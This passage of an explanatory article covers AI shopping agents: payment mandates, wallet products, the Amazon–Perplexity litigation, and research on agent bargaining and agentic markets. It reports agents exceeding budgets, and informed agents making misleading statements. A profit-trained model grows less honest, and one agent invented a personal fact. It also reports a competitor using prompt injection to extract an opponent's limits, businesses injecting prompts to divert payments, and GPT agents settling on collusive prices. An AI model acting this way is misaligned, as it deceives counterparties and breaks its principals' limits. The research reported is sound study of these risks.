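| Open Payment Mandate | The woman, or the agent's provider for her | A limit of $40, the acceptable payees and cards, the agent's public key, a link to the open Checkout Mandate | The credential provider and the payment processor |
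| Checkout | The shop | One filter, $36 with shipping, the return policy | The shop, against the closed Checkout Mandate |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | The shop's signed checkout and its hash | The shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | $36, the shop's name, the card, the same hash | The credential provider and the payment processor |
| Receipts | The shop for the checkout, the processor for the payment | Accepted or rejected, and the hash of the closed mandate | Whoever settles a dispute |

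The agent sends both Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the $36 against the limit and releases a payment token. The agent then sends the shop this token and the two Checkout Mandates. The shop confirms that the filter is on the list and that the hash matches its own checkout, and only then asks its processor to take the payment.

In the documentation's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one pair of sneakers from one shop for at most $200 within an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199.

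UCP (2026), the specification of Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles catalogues and carts, explains where the mandates fit into an order. The user's side signs a checkout that already carries the shop's signature, so neither side can later substitute a different version. Under UCP, shops must opt in by declaring their support for mandates in a file at a fixed address on their website, and the mandates are used only if the agent's platform supports them too.

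### What the limits can express

The woman asked for a filter that fits her fridge, for under $40, by Friday. The price limit is easy to put in the mandate, but "fits our fridge" is not, because the checkout limit on items is a list of particular products. The agent therefore has to work out which filters fit before she signs, and if it lists the wrong one, she has to notice the mistake on the consent screen.

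Friday delivery is even harder to specify. The documentation defines two types of limit for checkouts and eight for payments, but none covers delivery. One restricts a date, but only the date of payment. Developers may define new types, but a shop that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as violated. The shop can then send the agent back for the woman's approval, which is a sensible fallback but interrupts her when she wanted the agent to act without her.

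In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number and the price, but somebody has to turn "close" into a list of acceptable seats. The price limit can also be written incorrectly. AP2's documentation requires software to state a maximum in whole cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which would be a limit of about a dollar.

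AP2 relies mainly on expiry to determine whether permission still holds. It recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task needs, and that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates. If the woman finds a spare filter at home, she has to cancel through that software, because the specification doesn't cover managing mandates anywhere else. AP2 also doesn't yet define how one shopping agent delegates to another, including how a specialist agent given the job by hers would prove that its authority comes from her.

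### What an arbiter could check

Suppose the filter arrives and doesn't fit, and the woman disputes the charge. An arbiter with all the records can verify each signature, recompute the hash of the shop's checkout and check that it matches the one in the Payment Mandate. The receipts show which closed mandates the shop and its processor accepted. Under AP2, records that pass these checks can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties each saw.

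Such evidence would settle some disputes quickly. If the charge was $46, the credential provider and the processor let through a payment above her limit. If the filter was not on her list, the shop accepted an order it should have refused. If the shop claims it offered a different return policy, the policy it signed contradicts that claim.

More likely, the wrong filter was on the list the woman signed. In that case, every signature is valid and every check was correct, and the mistake happened somewhere between her request and the list. The mandates don't include her original request or the agent's search, so the arbiter would need the agent's own audit records. AP2 sets no rules for how long anyone must keep the mandates or how an arbiter obtains them.

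AP2 allows two ways to vouch for a user's consent. In one, an outside issuer, which could be her bank, gives her a digital credential that works with many agents. In the other, the agent's provider shows her the mandate and signs it with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but the proof of her consent then comes from the company whose agent may have made a mistake. A shop also has to decide separately whether to trust each provider, which favours large providers.

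### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

The most prominent payment product for agents so far doesn't let them buy on their own. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) announced a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and never shows the agent the user's card details. It is initially available in the United States to ChatGPT Pro subscribers who use dots, OpenAI's personal agents.

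A ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains that this creates a record of the purchase she authorised. The card network then supplies a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the payment to her real card. She keeps her card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, and the business still handles delivery and returns.

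In AP2's terms, this is a purchase with the human present. A shop can accept the substitute number with its existing payment system, which is a practical advantage over signed mandates. Planted text also can't trick the agent into revealing a card number it doesn't have. But the text could still get the wrong item into the cart, and the user would have to spot it. If the filter were the first delivery of a subscription, a correct total of $36 might not alert her.

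OpenAI acknowledges that websites may block its agents by accident and that payment and risk systems need to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. Shops have spent years training their fraud filters to flag automated buyers, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, warns that these filters may still stop Wallet purchases. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers and service providers deliberately ban agents from their platforms.

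The approval step is meant to be temporary, and Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), the Harvard fellow Shlomit Wagman goes further and argues that the safeguard should not last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. For now, though, approval is more useful than she suggests. The experiments with programmers showed that people approve carelessly when they get dozens of requests, but few households make dozens of purchases a day, and a cart with a price on it is easier to judge than a line of code.

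Visa connected its network to ChatGPT in June, and it too expected people to approve most purchases at first, according to Fortune (2026). Its controls resemble AP2's limits. WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* lists them as spending caps, required approvals and approved merchants. The main difference is that a card network can also set rules for what its member banks and merchants must do when a payment goes wrong, whereas AP2 is an open format that any payment method could use.

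Visa intends to keep judging disputes by whether the consumer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. But its executive Jack Forestell told Global News that this might change if both did their part and "something happened in the middle", which is where the agent acts. Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases. These changes should help identify them but won't make an agent choose the right filter.

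Mastercard's Agent Pay has so far focused more on businesses. In one example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy advertising and web services for a launch. Mastercard writes that Agent Pay "guarantees" that agents' transactions stay aligned with what users intend. No payment system can guarantee that, because it receives only the order, which may not match what the user intended.

A shop may therefore face several schemes at once, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol that OpenAI developed with Stripe. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one to win, because probably none will. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies were working in September to connect their protocols.

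### Bad judgement, stolen keys and new identities

Wagman imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to record priorities and conditions as well as prices, such as a rule against booking anything nonrefundable without asking. That rule would have stopped the agent from booking the flights without asking, because software can check whether a fare is refundable. It is less clear how a mandate could have prevented the hotel booking, unless the family had thought to include being near the beach.

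AP2 doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose well, but its documentation says its checks strictly limit the damage if planted text leads the agent to a poor choice. That limit is weaker than it sounds, because a hijacked agent could use one open mandate to sign for several purchases at several shops, each under $40. AP2 forbids this, but the rule binds the software around the agent's own model. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject the duplicates but don't have to. If none of them does, ten purchases could cost her nearly $400.

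Thieves get less from a stolen mandate than from a stolen card number. A closed Payment Mandate works for only one checkout, and an open one is useless without the agent's private key. A thief with both the open mandate and the key could buy only the listed products from the listed shops, and only until the mandate expired. But none of the defined limits covers the delivery address, so the thief might have them sent to himself if the shop didn't check. Stealing a provider's signing key would be much worse, because the thief could sign mandates in the name of any of the provider's users. AP2 therefore requires providers to keep that key where their agents cannot access it.

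Signatures also do little to protect shops from an agent with a bad record. Keys are easy to make, so an agent that has cheated a hundred sellers can come back with a new key and no history. AP2 aims to constrain agents whether or not they are trustworthy, and leaves it to other protocols to decide which agents a shop should deal with. This is reasonable for a simple purchase, because the shop cares mainly about getting paid. The agent's record matters more if the agent can hurt the shop after payment, for example by returning used goods on a large scale. The shop then needs an identity that is hard to replace, usually the provider's or the principal's. Registers of agents are one proposal for supplying it.

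A lasting identity reduces privacy because it lets shops and payment companies connect everything a person's agents do. AP2 limits this by splitting the information. The shop sees the items, and the credential provider sees the amount and the payee. AP2 also hides each acceptable shop on the woman's list behind its own hash. The agent reveals only the shop it is buying from, so that shop doesn't learn which competitors she would have considered. In a dispute, an arbiter can use the hash common to both parts of the information to recombine them.

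The separation is incomplete because one company may play several of the roles. A shop that processes its own payments, for example, may see that her limit was $40 when it charged her $36. By then it can't raise the price of that order, but it could charge her more for the next one. Using a new key for every purchase would make an agent harder to track, but it would also let dishonest agents escape their bad records. A system therefore has to give up some privacy to make reputations reliable.

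### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

None of these protocols applies when an agent uses its principal's account. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can shop on Amazon for a user. The companies' public dispute over this began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that kept the agent from buying on Amazon during the case.

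On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. In the court's view, the user is the one who accesses the site, acting through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

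Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Comet's agent may therefore shop on Amazon for now, but the appeal concerned only the injunction. The suit itself was still continuing in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

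Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. The judges were predicting how one claim under hacking law would turn out, and courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow them. A shop may also still be able to enforce its terms of use against the customer, or block agents by technical means if it can recognise them. Recognising them is difficult because an agent that logs in with the user's account gives the shop only the user's name.

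## How agents bargain with each other for their users

Every purchase so far had a fixed price. The shop asked $36, and the woman's agent could pay it or go elsewhere. But people haggle over used cars, rents, salaries and supply contracts, and agents have begun to do some of this for them. As Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and an agent called FishBargain haggles for private sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand site.

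When both sides use agents, the price depends partly on which agent bargains better. A spending limit keeps a buyer from paying more than she can afford, but she can't tell from the limit whether her agent could have paid less.

### Private limits and the gap between them

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, use the sale of a bag of rice to explain bargaining. The buyer could get the same rice elsewhere for $2.00, and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1.00. These are their reservation prices, the limits beyond which each would do better to walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off. Bargaining decides how they split the $1.00 gap, which economists call the surplus. An even split would mean a price of $1.50.

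Usually each side knows only its own limit. The buyer's agent therefore opens low and the seller's opens high, and each counteroffer gives the other side a hint about how much further it can push. An agent that reveals its limit risks a deal at exactly that price. The agents also need a stopping rule, and typically they stop when one side accepts or walks away, or when they reach a set number of rounds.

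*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents bargain over consumer goods. Both agents are given each product's retail price, but only the seller's agent is given the wholesale price, and it is instructed not to sell for less. The buyer's agent has a budget it must not exceed. The buyer's agent writes first, and the two then take turns. After each round, a separate model records the latest price and classifies the buyer's response as acceptance, rejection or neither. Talks that reach 30 rounds without a decision count as rejected.

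If the talks end in a deal after T rounds at the price p_a^T, the price reduction rate (PRR) is the discount from the retail price:

PRR = (p_r − p_a^T) / p_r

One product in the experiment's dataset is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. The five budget levels would work out like this:

| Budget level | Formula for β | Budget for the Camry | Prices that respect both limits |
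|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × p_r | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | p_r | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Middle | (p_r + p_w) / 2 | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
| Wholesale | p_w | $21,596 | Only $21,596 |
| Low | 0.8 × p_w | $17,276.80 | None |

Suppose the buyer's agent has the middle budget and opens at $22,500. The seller's agent asks for $26,000, the buyer's agent goes up to $23,500, and they settle at $24,200. The PRR is (26,995 − 24,200) / 26,995, or 10.4%. The buyer learns that her agent got more than 10% off, but the seller could have gone down to $21,596, a discount of 20%. Of the $2,699.50 between the seller's limit and hers, the seller got $2,604 and she got $95.50. She can't work this out because she never sees the wholesale price.

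### What went wrong with older models

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model bargained as both buyer and seller with every model, including itself, for 50 items (cars, electronic devices and properties) at all five budgets. Newer models have replaced all nine, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later experiments took up the problems they showed.

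The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its average discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller. This is plausibly because a buyer that doesn't haggle at all still pays only about the retail price, whereas a weak seller can give away its whole margin.

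In a smaller comparison, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, gave an average discount of 6.1% when it was both buyer and seller. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer instead, the discount fell to 3.0% and the buyer paid about 2% more, which is about $500 on a Camry. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount rose to 17.4% and the seller took in 14% less. The seller's costs stayed the same, so its profit must have fallen by more than 14%.

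Some agents also broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the budget in 11.8% of its negotiations as a buyer and sold below the wholesale price in 7.9% of its negotiations as a seller. Six of the nine models exceeded the budget less than 3% of the time. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone. The buyer's agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought it.

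A generous budget could also lead a buyer's agent to overpay. Some sellers' agents asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers' agents answered, although they were instructed to reveal it only if necessary. The sellers' agents then aimed for that figure, and some buyers ended up paying more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within budget. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap may not reflect how hard the agents bargained, though, because every deal at the lowest budget broke either the buyer's limit or the seller's.

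Weaker buyers sometimes kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. Zhu and colleagues call this a deadlock. It wastes computing time but costs the user less than a bad purchase.

The $900 iPhone purchase is the easiest of these failures to prevent. A payment system that checks a signed limit of $500 would refuse the charge, even if the model had agreed to it. The same check would not stop an agent with a $1,200 limit from paying $1,100 for a $1,000 phone.

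### Fewer blunders, but still unequal shares

Newer models rarely agree to a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in three tiers of capability, negotiate supply contracts. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Agents in the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. Those in the middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, never did. Nearly 99% of negotiations ended in agreement, but a profitable deal always existed in this experiment, so we can learn little from it about whether the agents would walk away if there were no such deal.

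The gains were still often split unevenly. When a model bargained with itself, the buyer got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When flagship models from different providers bargained with each other, Gemini-3-Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got 27% as a seller.

Whether a stronger model gets a larger share of the gains depends on the model it bargains with. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger buyer did slightly better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Across providers, capability did not predict which model gained more. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise reports no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results.

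Models differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 recent models run a simulated online business and measures how much of the bargaining range each keeps when it buys from suppliers. Accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596. A shopper choosing between two agents couldn't easily discover such a difference, because general rankings of models don't measure it reliably.

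How patient the agents were told to be affected the split far more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu gave each agent a patience setting between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a deal made one round later is worth 90% as much to the agent, and at 0.4 it is worth 40% as much. These settings explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. Since a round takes seconds, a firm loses almost nothing by making its agent more patient than the firm itself is. However, each agent in the experiment had access to the other's setting, which real counterparties would keep private. A consumer may not know that such a setting exists, or who chose it.

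### Knowledge and honesty

An agent that knows the other side's limit ought to have an advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each playing both sides of a sale of a cheap household item. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal.

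With all five models, the agent that knew less got more of the surplus. When Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides and only the seller knew both sides' price limits, the buyer got 69% of the surplus and the seller got 28%, with the rest lost in the few negotiations that failed. The agents that knew only their own limit often opened with a price the other side could not have accepted. The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. This is the opposite of what game theory predicts, and it means a user can't assume that giving her agent more information will get her a better price.

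The informed agents tried and failed to exploit what they knew. A judging model rated how honest they were about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness even against their own interest. The averages were close to 1, the score for misleading but technically true statements. One seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit from bargaining. The model got better deals and became less honest. A provider that trains an agent to serve its user well may therefore be training it to mislead the people its user deals with. *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation tests whose full title describes leading agents' performance as "MBA-level", also found differences in deception between models that can't be seen from their deals alone. It lists trustworthiness among the open problems.

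Lawyers have long had to serve their clients while following rules about what they may say to the other side. According to Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* (2026), before letting its own agents negotiate, Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party.

### Project Deal

The experiments above used made-up buyers and sellers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents trade their real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, without consulting the people they represented.

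Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's most capable models at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was all-Opus. Participants didn't learn which one it was until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

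In the markets that mixed the two models, participants made about two more deals when they had Opus than when they had Haiku, the weaker model. Across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, $20.05. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same person. The models were assigned at random, but the deals were not. Anthropic notes that these figures may overstate Opus's advantage in haggling if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

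The participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their results with Opus and eleven preferred their results with Haiku, a split that is also compatible with chance.

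These results are weaker evidence than they seem that users don't notice when they have a weaker agent. With 28 people, a real preference for Opus might not show up. The fairness scale may also hide what users noticed. If one end stood for "unfair to the buyer" and the other for "unfair to the seller", a Haiku user who paid too much for one thing and charged too little for another would average 4, even if she noticed both. The loss may also have been too small to bother someone who had just cleared out a closet. The real market had about 2.7 deals per participant, each with a buyer and a seller, so at that rate a person with Haiku instead of Opus would have lost about $14 over the week.

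Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for this were not significantly more likely to sell. They got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had requested in their interviews. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy, and his agent stayed in character from one listing to the next.

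The agents also filled gaps in what they knew. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy since moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person online. The invented move was funny among colleagues, but a similar invention in a letter to a landlord could be a false statement made in the tenant's name.

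The participants volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents, and traded with colleagues using money the company had given them, so none had much reason to cheat. Both models also came from one provider, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that a stronger model's advantage may not carry over to agents from different providers. Project Deal's main strength is that it compares the same person's belongings under two models, which a normal market never does.

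### Warm agents and dominant agents

Instructions mattered more in a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The preliminary and final rounds together included 180,098 negotiations. A language model then rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness).

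Over all negotiations, warm agents did better than cold ones because they reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms in the deals they reached but were more likely to end up with none. For example, an agent that gained $10 per deal but closed only 60% of its negotiations would average $6 per negotiation, less than the $6.80 average of an agent that gained $8 per deal and closed 85%.

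The participants wrote their own instructions, so those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes setting warmth and dominance directly, in small steps, which would separate their effects from those of the rest of the instructions. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has most of the power, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold.

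These results are more consistent with Project Deal's than they first appear. The competitors spent days testing their instructions, whereas an employee who told an interviewer to "negotiate hard" gave a tone but no strategy. Project Deal was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

The agent that claimed the most value in the competition did so by prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that led the opposing model to reveal its bargaining position, and it then pressed for better terms whenever an offer fell short of that position. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Opposing agents rated their dealings with it among the worst in the competition. A person negotiating directly might have noticed the trick, but a user who receives only the final price would not learn that her agent had revealed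 her limit.

The overall winner used a less hostile method. Its instructions made the agent analyse its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and keep that analysis hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both what it gained and how its counterparts rated it.

### What a description of the buyer gives away

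Agents can reveal a buyer's maximum price without being tricked or stating a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) studied agents buying wireless headphones. In one version, the agent received no budget, only one of six descriptions of the buyer, ranging from a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" to an audiophile with an expensive home system. The researchers had assigned each buyer a maximum price, from $50 to $500. In the other version, the agent received only the maximum price and an order to keep it secret.

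The agent then talked to a sales agent for up to four turns. A third model, which had no list of products or prices, read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Alavi and Nozari ran 60 conversations for each of the twelve cases, 720 in all.

With descriptions, the estimates followed the assigned prices closely, rising by an average of $100 for every $100 increase in the assigned price. With secret budgets, they rose by only $21. The average estimate was $88 for the student and $510 for the audiophile.

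The slope depended little on the agent mentioning that its buyer was a student. When Alavi and Nozari had a model delete every reference to the buyer's job, home, hobbies and finances from the conversations, the slope fell only to 0.93, because agents still shopped differently for different buyers. An agent acting for the student considered whether $90 headphones were worth $40 more than the $50 pair, while one acting for the audiophile asked about lossless sound. When the researchers instead removed all financial words from the descriptions before the shopping began, the slope was 0.85.

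Alavi and Nozari call this "role coherence", meaning that an agent behaves consistently with the person it has been told to represent. The agent isn't breaking any instruction, so telling it to be discreet doesn't solve the problem. They suggest changing how shopping agents work instead, for example by adding an intermediary that hides who is asking. Each change they suggest makes the agent's advice less personal.

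The experiment shows that a seller could collect this information from ordinary conversations, but it has important limitations. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, so it was interpreting the behaviour of another copy of itself, and a different model might do this less well. The buyers' "true" spending limits were the researchers' guesses about such people. A real graduate student may spend $300 on headphones because music is her one luxury, and an agent told only that she is a student could lead the seller to underestimate how much she would pay. The sales agent also had fixed prices with a discount of up to 10%, so nobody in the experiment paid more because of what their agents revealed.

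A secret budget reveals less than a description does, but it gives the agent little information for choosing between products. A description helps the agent choose but may also help the seller set the price.

### A loss that nobody reports

A user can complain about a bad deal only if she can recognise it. If her agent spends $900 on an iPhone when her budget was $500, she can see the overspending on her bank statement. But if the agent agrees to pay $24,200 when the seller would have taken $22,500, or reveals through its questions that she can afford more, the deal looks like an ordinary purchase. It would also pass Visa's test for disputes, since the customer meant to buy and the merchant processed the order correctly.

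Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether the organisation that deployed the agent, the AI provider, or the person who wrote its instructions would answer for a bad deal. But people who don't know they got a worse deal won't hold any of them to account. The participants in Project Deal could find out that the weaker model struck worse deals only because Anthropic ran the same market several times and published the comparison.

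This seems to matter little when only one buyer and a few dollars are involved. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. A person with a weak agent may still be better off than without one, since many would never have got round to selling the old bike. People who haggle badly have also always paid more than those who haggle well, and nobody owes them the difference.

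Small losses matter more when a product has millions of users. If ten million shoppers each overpay by $2.45, they lose $24.5 million in total, but none of them loses enough to investigate. People who haggle for themselves also know roughly how good they are, and a poor haggler can bring a friend to the car dealer. Users can't judge an agent's skill from how it writes, because a weak model sounds as polite and confident as a strong one. Users who say they are satisfied liked the deal they got, but they had no better one to compare it with.

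A user also cannot tell an agent that bargains badly from one that favours somebody else. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that providers and deployers may steer agents toward their own interests and cause "invisible harm", and proposes a duty of loyalty.

The provider can find such losses much more easily. It can run the same negotiation with several models, as Anthropic did, and test its agent as both buyer and seller against other companies' agents. A large seller could learn something similar by recording which agents settle early and which hold out. Unless the provider runs such tests, the seller may know more about how good a shopper's agent is than the shopper does.

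## What happens in markets with many agents

Buyers have to find a seller before they can bargain, and listings often leave out what they want to know. A restaurant's website may not say whether it has outdoor tables or would serve the enchiladas without cheese. A customer could phone twenty restaurants to ask, but few people would bother, and an agent that only reads the websites for her will find the same gaps. If the restaurants have agents too, hers can ask all twenty within seconds, with almost no effort. She may then find a restaurant that suits her better than any she would have chosen from the listings.

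This is the main economic argument for agentic markets, in which agents represent buyers, sellers or both. It assumes that the agents ask the right questions and compare the answers. Even if they do, the result for everyone depends on how thousands of separate choices combine.

### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the argument in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Every customer and every business has an agent. The agents deal with each other through a central server, which allows five actions: searching for businesses, sending text messages, sending order proposals with items and prices, paying for proposals, and fetching new messages. Only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can send proposals.

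All the customers and businesses were synthetic. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another, and the larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. One customer wanted a crispy flautas plate at a place with outdoor seating and live music. A search returned only names and descriptions, so her agent had to ask the restaurants for any other details.

Bansal and colleagues measured what each purchase was worth to the customer:

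U = V × F − P

V is the value of a satisfactory order, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price. Suppose the flautas cost $11 on average, so V is $22. An agent that pays $10 at a restaurant with both amenities gains $12 for its customer. If it pays $9 at a restaurant without live music, she loses $9. Counting the full price as a loss is harsh, since she still gets her dinner, but it makes mistakes easy to count. Consumer welfare is the sum of U over all purchases.

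Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when the server gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request. Welfare fell with ordinary keyword search. The leading companies' models still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without knowing its amenities, so asking questions helped.

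When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, so they mostly missed the promised benefit of being able to question many businesses with little effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business, but contacting more businesses didn't generally lead to better purchases.

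### Fast offers and false claims

One reason is that the agents rarely waited to compare offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, enough to shut out better offers that arrived later. The advantage was smaller in at least one case, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. Even so, a restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food.

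The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks, though aggressive prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to mislead, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business.

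Newer models have replaced all of these and may compare offers more carefully. The simulated market was also static, so agents could not learn from bad purchases and businesses could not lose customers by lying. The results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens now.

If an agent is told to find the lowest price but takes the first offer, it has made a mistake, and its provider can try to correct it. Responsibility is harder to assign when every agent does what its principal asked and harm still results.

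### High prices without an agreement

In many countries, competitors who agree to keep prices high break the law. Pricing agents can arrive at high prices without agreeing to anything.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two agents set the prices of competing products for 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them the competitor was a computer. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation.

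Each unit cost 1 to make. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. In 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, GPT-4 agents settled on prices above the competitive price. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive price.

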